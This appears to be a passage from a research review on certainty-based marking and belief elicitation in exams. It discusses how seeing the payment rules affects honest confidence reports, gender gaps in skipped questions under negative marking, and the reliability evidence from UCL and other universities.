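### Why the numbers led people astray

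Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the results. The lottery should have removed its effect, and participants who were more cautious in a few separate choices between gambles and sure sums were no more likely to misreport. But so few choices measure risk aversion only roughly, so a weak link with misreporting could have gone unnoticed.

The calculator, which did the multiplication for participants and showed them the last column of the first table, helped to separate failure to combine the chances from other effects of the payments. With it, false reports at chances other than 50% fell from 53% to 40%, though this difference was also borderline. Danz and colleagues estimate that 38% of the false reports in the third group came from the task itself, for example through confusion, about 25% from failing to combine the chances, and the remaining 37% from something else about the payments.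 These shares are rough because they assume that the groups were otherwise alike.

Some people may prefer similar chances of winning in both cases, even if that lowers their overall chance. The researchers tested this by offering 162 people a choice of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, with the same chances of winning as before but no mention of beliefs or accuracy. When the first ticket in the pair had a 20% chance of counting, 51% of people chose a more even pair than the one with the best overall chance. Another 20% chose a less even pair than that one, so at most 29% picked the best. These people were not misreporting anything, since nobody had asked what they believed.

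Participants who knew only that honest reporting was in their interest may have had an easy job, because they could copy the number on the screen. A student can't do that in an exam. This is less of a concern for the reports after each ball, because participants then had to work out a new chance. Suppose the red urn holds four red balls and one blue, the blue urn holds four blue and one red, and each urn is equally likely to be used. Drawing a red ball then raises the chance that the red urn is in use from 50% to 80%.

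Few people did such calculations exactly, so the researchers counted reports that were off by more than 15 percentage points. These made up 33% of reports among people who saw the payments, and 25% to 28% in most of the other conditions. When the correct chance was not close to 50% or either end of the scale, people who saw the payments reported exactly 50% four times as often as those who didn't (12% compared with 3%). Seeing the payments had a smaller effect than it did for known chances, but in the same direction.

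Danz and colleagues then repeated an earlier experiment in which people judged their own performance. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, working in groups of four, added two-digit numbers and estimated their chances of finishing first, second, third and last. Among 74 students who didn't see the payments, men put their chance of finishing first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among 68 who did see them, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

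The researchers conclude that seeing the payments hid a real difference in confidence. Their other results make this plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The two gaps differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so chance could explain the 11 points.

### Replications and related experiments

The result doesn't seem to be limited to lottery payments. Danz and colleagues used ordinary quadratic payments with two online groups of 60 people each. When the true chance wasn't 50%, false reports were again more common among people who saw the payment details (39%) than among those who didn't (26%).

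Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found the same effect with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. A participant states her chance of being right, say 70%, and a computer draws a percentage at random. If the draw is above 70%, she enters a lottery with the drawn percentage as her chance of winning the prize. If it is below 70%, she wins the prize only if her answer is right. Honesty is her best strategy because she then gives up the bet on her answer only for a lottery with better odds. Sun's participants made more false reports when they learned about the incentives, even though they spent just as long on the task. Sun attributes this to misunderstanding.

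A misreport of 10 points lowers the chance of winning by only half a percentage point under this method, compared with 1 point under Hossain and Okui's rule. But a weak incentive doesn't have to produce bad reports. *In search of good probability assessors* compared ways to elicit confidence judgments in an experiment, and matching probabilities performed best on calibration and discrimination. A matching probability is the known chance of winning a prize that a person considers as good as a bet on the event. This result and Sun's can both be right, because this experiment compared different methods, while Sun's tested whether people should see how one method pays.

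*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This makes it less likely that the original analysis contained an error, but it can't show whether other people would behave like the Pittsburgh students. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews the wider literature and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

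Researchers still have reason to pay for accuracy. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people reported more accurately under proper scoring rules than improper ones, and when they were paid than when they weren't. Even the people in Pittsburgh who saw no numbers knew that they could win $8 and that accuracy gave them the best chance of doing so.

### Experiments with test questions

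Experiments with real test questions are closer to exams, but the chances involved are usually unknown. Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo (1997), in *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, compared seven testing methods in four subject areas, with different people using each method. How well a method worked depended on the subject area, and no method was best in all four.

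One method in the study was the improper scheme that adds the stated probability for a correct answer and deducts it for a wrong one. A student who understood this scheme had good reason to exaggerate her confidence, so her reports would be a poor guide to her beliefs. The study can help an examiner choose between tests, but it can't show which method made people most honest.

In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* (2002), the psychologist Yoella Bereby-Meyer and colleagues studied the simpler decision of whether to answer at all. They wanted to know whether presenting the same marks as gains or as losses changes how much people guess. They described hypothetical tests and asked participants how certain they would need to be before answering a question. The last of the three experiments used a task more like a real test.

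A follow-up, *Decision making under internal uncertainty*, used a general-knowledge test with 34 questions that people could solve and 6 that they couldn't. One group could only gain marks and the other could only lose them. These two kinds of scoring can be equivalent. For example, a 40-question test could give 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for anything else, or it could start everyone on 40 marks and take 1 away for each question they don't get right. A guess can only help under either rule.

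In the follow-up, the best strategy under either rule was also to answer every question, but participants were more willing to answer when they could only lose marks. This is consistent with prospect theory, which predicts that people take more risks when all their options look like losses.

The UCL marks mix gains and losses, so these results don't show in which direction the marks would shift a student's reports. The results do suggest that an examiner could change students' reports without changing the best strategy. For example, adding 6 to every mark, and giving 6 for a blank, would remove all negative marks and leave the thresholds at 67% and 80%. A student who dislikes negative marks might then choose level 3 more readily, unless she still thinks of 6 as zero.

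The unsolvable questions also let examiners know a student's real chance of being right. If students can only guess on a true/false question, that chance is 50% and the right choice is level 1. But a student who chooses level 3 may honestly believe that she knows the answer, so these questions test the accuracy of students' confidence better than their honesty.

### How laboratory payments compare with exam marks

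The Pittsburgh participants had very little to lose by misreporting. An error of 10 percentage points lowered their chance of winning $8 by 1 percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. Each report had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting, so the average loss was about half a cent.

Playing safe loses a larger share of the expected reward under the UCL scheme than in the experiment. A participant with a known 80% chance of winning who reports 50% lowers her expected winnings by 11%. A UCL student who is 80% sure of her answer and chooses level 1 gives up a third of her expected marks. At 90%, the participant loses 18% and the student 57%. Students who want the highest total therefore have a stronger reason than the participants did to avoid the safest report.

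Every answer also counts in an exam, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. In Pittsburgh, only two reports decided what a participant took home, so she had more reason to want a decent chance of winning on each. But an exam can affect a student's degree, and Armantier and Treich's theory suggests that risk-averse people may report less honestly as payments grow. We can't tell from the laboratory results whether students in an exam would misreport more than 53% of the time or less.

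Practice may also have different effects. The fifth Pittsburgh group became less honest with experience, whereas Gardner-Medwin expected UCL students to improve. But the two groups received different feedback. The Pittsburgh participants learned the chance of winning that each report gave them. Students using Moodle also see what percentage of their answers were right at each certainty level, so they can tell whether they are too cautious or too bold.

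### Whether to show students the marks

An examiner could respond to the Pittsburgh results by hiding the mark table and telling students only that honesty is in their interest. Of the 60 participants who were told only this, just one asked for the details at the end. Danz and colleagues accept that this approach produced the most accurate reports but are uneasy about it, because incentives are supposed to encourage honesty through people's understanding of them.

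Gardner-Medwin's argument for showing the marks is stronger for his own scheme than for a percentage scale. A participant can honestly report 80% without knowing how the payment works, because 80% has a meaning of its own. "Level 2" means nothing until a student knows either the marks or the thresholds. Replacing the level numbers with words such as "fairly sure" would bring back the differences in interpretation that he wanted to avoid.

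An examiner could give students the thresholds without the marks, but they would then have to trust that the thresholds were right. Davies's scheme, for example, had a middle level that was never the best choice. If he had hidden the marks and told the class to report honestly, the students who trusted him most would have lost marks. With the table of marks in front of them, at least some could work out the best strategy.

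The marking scheme may not stay secret for long either. Misreporting in the fifth Pittsburgh group rose within ten rounds as people learned what their reports earned. Students who see their marks for each answer on practice tests could work out the UCL table in an afternoon, and those who did so first would have an advantage in the exam.

Students shown the full table may still notice the 6-mark penalty and overlook how rarely a well-chosen level 3 incurs it. The calculator results are the best clue to reducing that risk. People who could see their overall chance of winning misreported less often, and their false reports no longer tended towards 50%. A graph of the average mark at each level, with the thresholds marked, gives students the same help without arithmetic. Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for a few broad ranges instead of exact percentages, so that a wrong choice can reduce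 the reward more. The three UCL levels already do this, except for students close to a threshold.

The Örebro students had the full penalty table and their teacher's assurance that reporting their confidence honestly would earn them more marks, but no comparison group took the same test without the table. Examiners could make that comparison in practice quizzes by giving half the class the marks and thresholds and the other half only the thresholds. They could add a few true-or-false questions where the chance of being right is known, such as "A card drawn from a full pack will not be a heart." The answer "true" has a 75% chance of being right, so an honest student who wants the most marks should choose level 2.

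## Gender differences in stated confidence and in skipped questions

Women tend to leave more questions blank than men on tests with negative marking, which is different from stating low confidence in an answer. Yet these tests provide most of the evidence for the common suggestion that certainty-based marking must disadvantage women because they are supposedly less confident or more averse to risk.

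Suppose a man and a woman each believe they have a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options. A right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses a quarter of a mark, so answering would earn either of them 0.25 marks on average. He answers and she leaves it blank, even though both would honestly say 40% if an examiner asked how sure they were.

### Who leaves questions blank

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) measured both skipping and stated confidence in the same people. She gave 406 participants at a Harvard laboratory 20 history questions from practice papers for the SAT subject tests, which American students took when applying to college. Each question had four options, and participants could skip any of them. Some participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, and others lost a quarter of a point. Even with the penalty, a blind guess earned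 a sixteenth of a point on average, so answering every question gave the highest expected score.

Without the penalty, only one person skipped any questions. With it, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84. The experimenter told some groups that the questions came from SAT papers and explained how colleges use the scores. These groups skipped about half as many questions, with averages of 1.1 for men and 2.0 for women, compared with 2.0 and 3.7 in the groups that heard no explanation. Baldiga suggests that the explanation may have reminded people of the usual SAT advice to guess after ruling out an option.

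Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, found a similar difference in a maths contest for pupils aged 10 to 17 in the Madrid region. They analysed 9,906 tests, each with 25 five-option questions. A right answer always earned 5 points and a wrong answer 0. A blank earned 0 on the first 13 questions and 1 on the last 12. Subtracting 1 point from each mark on the last 12 gives 4 for a right answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank, which is ordinary negative marking.

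Boys left an average of 0.5 questions blank in the first part and 4.5 in the second, while girls left 0.9 and 5.4. Relative to the usual spread of results, the gap was 0.17 standard deviations in the first part and 0.14 wider in the second. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the wider gap, because girls did not fall further behind in the second half of the three previous contests, which used the same marking scheme throughout.

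The extra gap in the second part was 0.26 standard deviations among the stronger pupils, but none was clear among the weaker ones. The extra gap also seemed to grow with age, from 0.02 at ages 10 and 11 to 0.24 at 16 and 17, although the difference between age groups was only borderline significant.

In the first part, where a guess could only help, 26% of girls and 20% of boys left at least one question unanswered. Avoiding risk doesn't explain these blanks. The students may have run out of time or misunderstood the rule.

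Skipping can also be the best choice. Riukula (2023), in *Gender differences in multiple-choice questions and the risk of losing points*, studied 139 women and 262 men on a microeconomics course at a Finnish university. Each multiple-choice question had five options. A right answer earned 2 or 3 points, depending on the question, and a wrong one lost 1. Students needed a 33% or 25% chance of being right to break even, so those who could only guess, with a 20% chance, did better on average to skip the question. Women left about 0.6 more questions blank in the second of two exams than men with similar results in the first.

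### What the blanks cost

Baldiga later asked the same 20 questions again and made everyone answer them. Participants who had faced the penalty got 39% of their skipped questions right the second time. At that rate, answering would have earned them about 0.24 points per skipped question. Women scored nearly half a point (about a tenth of a standard deviation) less on the original test than men who knew as much. That gap put them almost five places lower in groups of around 150.

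In Madrid, girls scored about 0.2 standard deviations below boys even when unanswered questions earned no points. Giving points for them widened the gap by about 0.04 standard deviations (roughly half a point out of 60) and moved girls about 10 positions further down a ranking of around 1,000. That matters little to most pupils, but it could decide who wins a prize or a place when many candidates have similar scores.

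| Study | Marks for right, wrong and blank | Extra blanks left by women or girls | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldiga | 1, -0.25, 0 | 1.3 of 20 | Nearly 0.5 points lower out of 20 |
| Iriberri and Rey-Biel | 5, 0, 1 | 0.9 of 12 | About 0.5 points lower out of 60, in addition to the existing gap |
| Riukula | 2 or 3, -1, 0 | 0.6 of 12 to 18 | 1.7 points lower out of 36 to 45 |

The Finnish difference of 1.7 points looks too large for skipping to explain. If women had answered the extra 0.6 questions they skipped and got 79% right, their usual rate on questions they answered, they would have gained about 1.3 points, with 3 points for each right answer. They were probably less sure of the questions they skipped, and at 50% right they would have gained only 0.6 points. The difference was also only borderline significant, so chance may account for part of it. Women did as well as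 men on the longer written calculations, and their total for the whole exam was not significantly lower.

In a study first circulated in 2018, Coffman and Klinowski compared results on Chile's national university entrance exam before and after the country removed the penalty for wrong answers. Iriberri and Rey-Biel report that Coffman and Klinowski, like Baldiga, found that scoring wrong answers and blanks differently significantly worsened women's results compared with men's.

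Other researchers found less harm. Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite Funk and Perrone, who found that women in a microeconomics class left more questions blank but weren't disadvantaged by it, perhaps because the women were more able on average. They also cite Akyol, Key and Krishna, who found that women lost marks but who thought the effect was small enough to justify keeping the penalty for wrong answers.

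### When the gap closes or changes direction

At the Bank of Italy, a heavier penalty for wrong answers closed the gender gap in skipped questions but not the gap in scores. The bank screened applicants for graduate jobs with a test of 120 four-option questions. Between 1998 and 2009, women made up 61.5% of applicants but only 35.5% of those hired, and most of this reversal happened at the test. Women skipped more questions than men, so the bank suspected that its scoring favoured people who took risks.

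In the 2010 and 2011 tests for law graduates, the bank raised the deduction for a wrong answer from 0.3 points to 0.7. Biancotti, Ilardi and Moscatelli (2013), in *The glass drop ceiling*, report that women then no longer left more blanks than men but still scored lower. This suggests that lucky guesses by men had not caused most of the earlier difference in scores. The evidence is limited because different people applied in different years and the bank did not assign the two penalties at random.

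The thresholds suggest why the gap in blanks may have closed. Under the old marks, answering raised the expected score if the chance of being right was above 23%, so even blind guesses were worthwhile and bold candidates had no reason to skip questions. The new marks raised the threshold to 41%, so bold candidates should also have left their most doubtful answers blank. A heavier penalty can therefore narrow the gap between bold and cautious people, because it makes skipping the best choice on more questions.

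Kelly and Dennick (2009), in *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations*, compared men's and women's results in 359 course assessments over eight years at the medical school in Nottingham. Women did significantly better in 85 assessments and men in 26. But the odds that men did significantly better were 16.7 times as high when an assessment included true/false questions with negative marking and the option to abstain.

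Kelly and Dennick then examined 15 of these true/false exams with especially large differences in men's favour. For every 100 questions, women left about three more blank and got about three fewer right, with no significant difference in wrong answers. Three extra blind guesses would have given men about 1.5 more right answers and 1.5 more wrong ones, so blind guessing doesn't explain this pattern. Either women left blank some questions that they would almost certainly have got right, or men knew more in these exams. The second is quite possible, because the researchers chose exams in which men had done better.

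In *Examining Gender Effects in Different Types of Undergraduate Science Assessment*, Kacprzyk, Parsons and colleagues compared exams with and without negative marking taken by the same students at University College Dublin. Women did significantly worse than men only in the two courses that deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. Early results suggest that the difference disappeared after the university dropped the deduction. However, the exams covered different subjects. The researchers also treated each year's ratio of women's to men's average scores as a single observation, so their main comparisons relied on only two figures for each exam.

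Some studies found no gender difference in scores under negative marking. Kacprzyk and colleagues mention two, one of medical students by Ricketts and colleagues and one of life science students by Bond and colleagues. Riukula describes research by Saygin and Atwater on Turkish university entrance exams, where the gender gap in skipped questions was larger in maths and on harder questions but reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk would not explain that reversal, so students' knowledge or confidence in each subject probably matters too.

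### Separating risk aversion, confidence and knowledge

A student may skip a question because she knows less, because she underestimates what she knows, or because she avoids the risk even though she has judged her chances correctly. Baldiga tried to measure all three. The second round of answers, in which nobody could skip, measured knowledge. Participants also stated their chance of being right on each answer and decided whether to accept 20 separate gambles. The gambles used the same scoring as the test, so someone who faced the penalty might be offered a 40% chance of winning 1 point and a 60% chance of losing a quarter of a point.

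Among people who had given equally good answers in the second round, women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to have skipped a given question. Adjusting for stated confidence barely reduced this gap. Adjusting for the riskiest gamble they had accepted reduced it to 3.9 points, so risk attitudes seemed to explain about a third of it.

The remaining two-thirds could also be due to attitudes to risk. If the gambles measured those attitudes imperfectly, they would account for only part of their effect. About a quarter of participants made inconsistent choices, accepting one gamble but turning down another with better odds. Participants also took more risks on the test than with the gambles. About 65% of men and 80% of women turned down a gamble with a 30% chance of winning, but men and women each skipped fewer than half of the questions when they were about 30% sure of the answer.

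Iriberri and Rey-Biel, by contrast, found that risk aversion explained most of the gap in Madrid. After the test, they asked pupils how sure they had needed to be to answer a question when leaving it blank earned 1 point. The choices ranged from "absolutely sure" to "always". Once they accounted for these replies, the extra gap in the second part was no longer significant.

But this question is almost the same as asking pupils how often they left blanks, so the answers are bound to explain much of the difference in blanks. Iriberri and Rey-Biel point out that the answers also depend on confidence. A girl who says she answered only when almost sure may dislike risk, or she may rarely have felt sure.

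Applicants to the Bank of Italy gave replies that are even harder to interpret. In a questionnaire after the test, men preferred the riskier option in two imaginary lotteries more often than women did. But men were also more likely to say that they had answered only questions they were sure or almost sure about. Biancotti and colleagues suggest that self-esteem may explain this, since a person who trusts his intuition will feel sure more often. They also tried to measure self-esteem, but the applicants' answers were too similar to be useful.

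Riukula had no data on risk aversion or confidence. She used results from the first exam to control for differences in knowledge, but women had also left more questions blank in that exam. Controlling for its multiple-choice marks could therefore hide part of the effect she wanted to measure. When she controlled only for marks on the written questions, the gender gap in the second exam rose from about 0.6 blanks to 0.7.

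### Do women state lower confidence?

Baldiga found almost no gender difference in confidence when everyone had to answer. Like Sun, she used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, but she replaced the lottery with an imaginary robot whose accuracy was random. Stating their confidence honestly was the best strategy for participants, however much they disliked risk.

Without the SAT explanation, men facing a penalty stated an average 77% chance of being right, and women 74%. With it, men stated 76% and women 78%. Neither difference was statistically significant. After allowing for which answers were right, women's stated chances were 0.6 percentage points lower than men's, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Both sexes were about 13 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they were overconfident, since they got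 only a little over 60% of the answers right.

Women may still rate themselves lower when asked about their general ability or their chance of beating others. Girls in the Madrid contest agreed less strongly than boys that they were good at maths. In the Santa Barbara experiment described in the previous section, women who didn't see how the payments worked gave themselves a lower chance of finishing first than equally successful men did. But a person can doubt herself in either way and still judge correctly how likely one answer is to be right. In Madrid, boys overestimated their number of right answers by 3.8 and girls by 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

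These results concern what women and men believe, which may differ from what they report when marks are at risk. Baldiga's method was designed to make risk attitudes irrelevant, but in the UCL scheme a higher certainty level carries a larger possible loss. Two students with the same belief may therefore report the same percentage to Baldiga but choose different levels in an exam.

Records from UCL provide a more direct test of whether women are more cautious than men. Gardner-Medwin separated the results of 190 women and 141 men in voluntary exercises and exams. If the women had been more cautious, they would have chosen higher confidence levels only when they were surer of their answers, and more of their answers at each level would have been right. He found no significant gender difference at any of the three levels, in either the exercises or the exams.

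The same records did show that both men and women were more cautious in exams, so the method could detect a change in caution. But a change within the same students is easier to detect than a difference between two groups. These were also medical students who had already practised with the scheme, and Gardner-Medwin accepts that men and women might differ when they first use it.

Students at Örebro were newer to such a scheme. At high confidence, women there overstated their chances of being right more than men did, though men's higher test scores may explain this. Neither set of records supports the idea that women generally understate their confidence under certainty-based marking.

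### A reasoning test with spread bets

*Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy* (Harrison, Ross and Swarthout, 2026) reports an experiment in which women did better than men when they could divide their bets between answers. Students at Georgia State University took the Raven Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test with 36 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a pattern with a missing piece and eight options for completing it. Students received either one token to place on a single option or 80 tokens to divide between the options as they wished.

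The researchers paid participants by a quadratic rule. If *r* is the share of tokens on the right option, their payments work out as $1 plus 2*r* dollars, minus the sum of the squares of the shares on all eight options. For someone who divides tokens equally between a few options, the rule gives these payments:

| Tokens | Payment if one of the chosen options is right | Payment if none is right |
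|---|---|---|
| All 80 on one option | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 40 on each of two | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| 20 on each of four | $1.25 | $0.75 |
| 10 on each of all eight | $1.13 | Not possible |

A participant who had no idea which option was right could therefore guarantee herself $1.13 by spreading her tokens evenly. With only one token, she had to guess and would earn 25 cents on average. Putting all 80 tokens on a favourite option earned more on average than spreading them evenly only if that option had at least a 56% chance of being right.

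When another group took the test on paper for a fixed $5, women did worse than men. Paying for right answers while allowing only one token improved women's results relative to men's, but not by a statistically significant amount. With 80 tokens, women earned a larger share of the possible money than men did. The researchers allowed for differences in age, race, field of study, religion and employment, and found a similar effect when they presented the puzzles in random order.

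Harrison and colleagues conclude that women are more intelligent than men when the test measures intelligence properly. That conclusion depends on counting earnings as intelligence. Allowing people to spread their tokens across answers raised average earnings by 17.5 percentage points of the maximum, but it didn't increase the share of tokens placed on right answers, so participants gained by showing how unsure they were rather than by solving more puzzles.

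The researchers believe women may have earned more because they judged their uncertainty better. But caution could also have helped, even if women's judgement was no better than men's. Suppose two people are each 80% sure of an option that has a 40% chance of being right. One puts all her tokens on it and can expect 80 cents. The other spreads hers evenly across the options and earns $1.13. Caution raises earnings here because both are overconfident. The same habit could lose students marks in an exam if they accurately judge how likely their answers are to be right.

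### What changes with a graded scale

A cautious student can always answer at level 1 under the UCL scheme, but she misses marks by avoiding level 3. The table compares her with a bold student on true/false questions. Under negative marking, a right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses 1.

| Chance of being right | Student | Choice and expected mark under negative marking | Choice and expected mark under the UCL scheme |
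|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Bold | Answers, 0.2 | Level 1, 0.6 |
| 60% | Cautious | Leaves a blank, 0 | Level 1, 0.6 |
| 90% | Bold | Answers, 0.8 | Level 3, 2.1 |
| 90% | Cautious | Answers, 0.8 | Level 2, 1.6 |

A cautious student loses marks on doubtful answers under negative marking, but on fairly reliable ones under the UCL scheme. If women were more cautious than men, a graded scale could move the disadvantage from women who know little to women who know a lot.

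Baldiga's gambles offer a rough idea of how large that disadvantage might be. Among people who faced the penalty, the riskiest gamble men accepted had an average chance of success of 39%, compared with 43% for women. The break-even point was 20%. If loss aversion alone explains these choices, men gave losses about 2.6 times the weight of gains and women about 3.1. Applying the same weights to the UCL marks gives these thresholds:

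| Decision | Threshold for highest expected mark | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on Baldiga's test | 20% | 39% | 43% |
| Move from level 1 to level 2 | 67% | 84% | 86% |
| Move from level 2 to level 3 | 80% | 91% | 92% |

The thresholds for men and women are closer under the UCL scheme, but more marks are at stake. Suppose students' chances of being right are spread evenly, from 25% to 100% on Baldiga's test and from 50% to 100% on true/false questions at UCL. Women would then lose about 1.4% of the maximum mark through extra caution on Baldiga's test, and 1.2% under the UCL scheme. On these assumptions, a graded scale changes where women lose marks but only slightly reduces the total.

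This calculation probably overstates everyone's caution, since Baldiga's participants took more risks on questions than on gambles. It also assumes that students judge each question separately, which would be a poor strategy in a long exam. Even so, it predicts that women's answers at each UCL level would be right only 1 or 2 percentage points more often than men's. Gardner-Medwin's comparison of 331 students might not have detected such a small difference, so his result is stronger evidence against a large gender gap than against a small one.

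An examiner can change the marking scheme so that cautious students lose fewer marks. Under Hassmén and Hunt's five-level scheme, a student who is 95% sure can expect 89 marks out of 100 at the top level and 86 at the one below, so she loses about 3% by choosing the lower level. Under the UCL scheme, the same student can expect 2.55 marks at level 3 and 1.8 at level 2, a loss of 29%. The smaller steps of the five-level scheme would therefore protect cautious students better.

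### What practice can change

Students can learn more from practice under certainty-based marking than under negative marking. If a woman leaves a question blank, she can't learn from her mark whether she would have been right. She could skip hundreds of questions she had a good chance of answering correctly and never notice. If she answers at level 1 or 2 instead, she learns how often she is right when she feels unsure.

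Feedback also shows students how many marks they lose by being too cautious, whether from self-doubt or fear of the penalty. Gardner-Medwin thinks students don't stay brash or diffident for long once they see the marks they lose.

His results fit that view, since these well-practised students showed no gender gap. But they may never have had one, because women who choose medicine may be no more cautious than the men on their course. To measure the effect of practice, researchers would need to follow men and women from their first test with the scheme and compare them with students who practise the same questions without reporting their confidence.

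Practice isn't always necessary, since women did better than men with 80 tokens in Harrison and colleagues' test even though participants saw no results until the end. The screen showed how much each option would pay if it was right and updated the amounts as participants moved their tokens. Examiners could try a similar display, with expected marks added, for students new to certainty-based marking.

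## Reliability, practice and acceptance in classroom use

Confidence reports take up exam time and give students an extra rule to learn, so teachers need a reason to ask for them. At UCL, these reports made exam scores more reliable, and at least part of the improvement reflected students' knowledge. There is much less evidence that practice makes students better at judging themselves. Students' opinions of the method vary widely between universities.

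### Measuring reliability

An exam is reliable if a second set of similar questions would put the students in much the same order. Universities rarely set everyone a second exam, so testers look for consistency within the first. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For an exam with *k* questions:

alpha = *k*/(*k* - 1) × (1 - sum of the variances of the questions / variance of the total marks)

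Variance measures how widely marks are spread. Suppose an exam has 250 questions whose variances add up to 40. If students who did well on one question were no more likely to do well on the others, the total marks would also have a variance of 40 and alpha would be 0. If the same students tend to do well throughout, their totals are more spread out. Totals with a variance of 400 would give an alpha of about 0.90.

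A split-half correlation measures how closely students' scores on the odd-numbered questions agree with their scores on the even-numbered ones, as if the two halves were separate exams. A correlation of 1 means that one half predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that neither half helps to predict the other.

Gardner-Medwin compared confidence marks with the number of right answers in the 17 UCL exams:

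| Measure | Number right | Confidence marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| Agreement between halves, whole class | 0.814 | 0.859 |
| Agreement between halves, bottom third | 0.428 | 0.560 |
| Prediction of number right on the other half, whole class | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| Prediction of number right on the other half, bottom third | 0.428 | 0.460 |

Certainty-based marking improved the correlation between exam halves most in the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who passes. Correlations are lower there because these students differ less in what they know, so luck explains more of the difference between their scores. Certainty-based marking reduces the effect of luck because a lucky guess at level 1 earns only a third as much as a right answer at level 3.

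### Whether the gain reflects knowledge or habit

Better agreement between the two halves of an exam doesn't prove that the exam measures knowledge better. A student who always overstates her confidence loses marks on both halves, which makes her two scores more consistent. Adding each student's height to both scores would also make them more consistent, even though height has nothing to do with knowledge.

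The last two rows of the table address much of this objection. Adding students' heights to their scores on one half of the exam would make those scores worse at predicting how many questions they got right on the other half. Confidence marks, however, predicted this better than the number of right answers did, so they must contain some extra information about knowledge.

Confidence marks probably also measure something that the number of right answers does not. If they measured exactly the same knowledge, only with less luck, their correlation with the number right on the other half should have been √(0.859 × 0.814), or about 0.836. The actual correlation was 0.829, an improvement on 0.814 about two-thirds as large as predicted. In the bottom third, the improvement was about half as large as predicted. Consistent differences in how well students judge their answers could explain the shortfall.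 Gardner-Medwin accepts that this skill accounts for some of the gain in reliability, but he regards it as part of knowledge.

Habitual over- or underconfidence could hardly have affected these results, because Gardner-Medwin had already adjusted the scores of students who consistently chose too high or too low a certainty level. It could have a larger effect in an exam without those adjustments.

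Students may also find the raw marks discouraging. Gardner-Medwin (2013) points out in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* that students who get 80% of their answers right typically earn only 50% of the maximum. He therefore recommends adding a bonus to the percentage of right answers, as Moodle does, and found that a conversion factor of about 10% gave the most reliable scores. The correlation between halves of the exam rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which he equates to adding 57% more questions. He chose the factor using the same exams in which he measured the gain, so the estimated gain may be slightly too high.

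Extra questions and confidence reports both take time. *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)* (Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie, 2025) describes exams in Tehran that allowed 90 seconds for each question and another 15 for the confidence report, or 17% more time. If an examiner cares only about how many questions students can get right, the improvement from 0.814 to 0.829 at UCL is worth about a quarter more questions, so confidence reports would be a slightly better use of time than a longer exam. But on true/false questions that take only 30 seconds, another 15 seconds would be a 50% increase, and the examiner would do better to ask more questions.

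### Results from other universities

Gardner-Medwin cites a 1969 paper by Ahlgren as earlier evidence that confidence marking improves reliability, but reviewers in the following two decades found contradictory results. Most of the more recent studies measured something other than reliability, so they have done little to settle the question.

In *A Comparative Study between the Conventional MCQ Scores and MCQ* (2015), Ghadermarzi, Yazdani and colleagues gave 117 medical students in Iran a trial exam of 100 multiple-choice questions and marked it both with confidence reports and with ordinary negative marking. The average gap between the top and bottom thirds of the class was 37.3 points with confidence marks and 36.4 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a reliability of 0.977 for the exam but don't compare the reliability of the two kinds of marking.

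The marking scheme may have limited any benefit. At the three confidence levels, a right answer to a five-option question earned 0.33, 0.66 or 1 mark, and a wrong one lost 0, 0.08 or 0.33. Choosing the middle level over the lowest broke even at a 20% chance of being right, the same as a blind guess. Students therefore never had a reason to prefer the lowest level, and the scheme effectively had only two useful levels.

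Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, use "reliability" in a different sense. They tested whether confidence marks favoured students with a particular learning style, such as visual or auditory, and found no evidence of this. The theory of learning styles is disputed. The 89 students in Ljubljana averaged 79.8% for right answers and 80.4% with the confidence bonus, but many of their rankings changed. Without a measure of reliability or a second test, nobody can tell whether the new ranking was better.

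Changes in students' ranking can affect who passes. Rashidi and colleagues analysed 935 results from ten exams, each marked both ways. Of the 794 passes by number right, 85 became fails with confidence marks, while 34 of the 141 fails became passes. The researchers suspect that confidence marks failed students who had guessed and passed students who knew more, but they accept that they would need another measure of competence to prove it. Both methods used a pass mark of 10 out of 20, but the average score was 13.1 by number right and 12.3 with confidence marks, so more students would probably have failed even if confidence marks were no better at identifying weak students. The paper's conclusion that confidence marks produced higher average scores and pass rates contradicts its own results.

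Rashidi and colleagues also discuss Barr and Burke's *Using confidence-based marking in a laboratory setting* (2013), a chiropractic education paper that reported a significant correlation between confidence marks and the number of right answers. The correlation provides little evidence about whether the confidence reports helped, because both scores count the same right answers.

In *Formative Assessment of Diagnostic Testing in Family Medicine with Comprehensive MCQ*, sixth-year medical students chose medical tests from a long list and stated their certainty. Their scores were more spread out than in the standard exam, which the researchers thought would make the students easier to rank. But a wider spread helps only if it reflects differences in knowledge, and the long list of options may have caused some of the spread.

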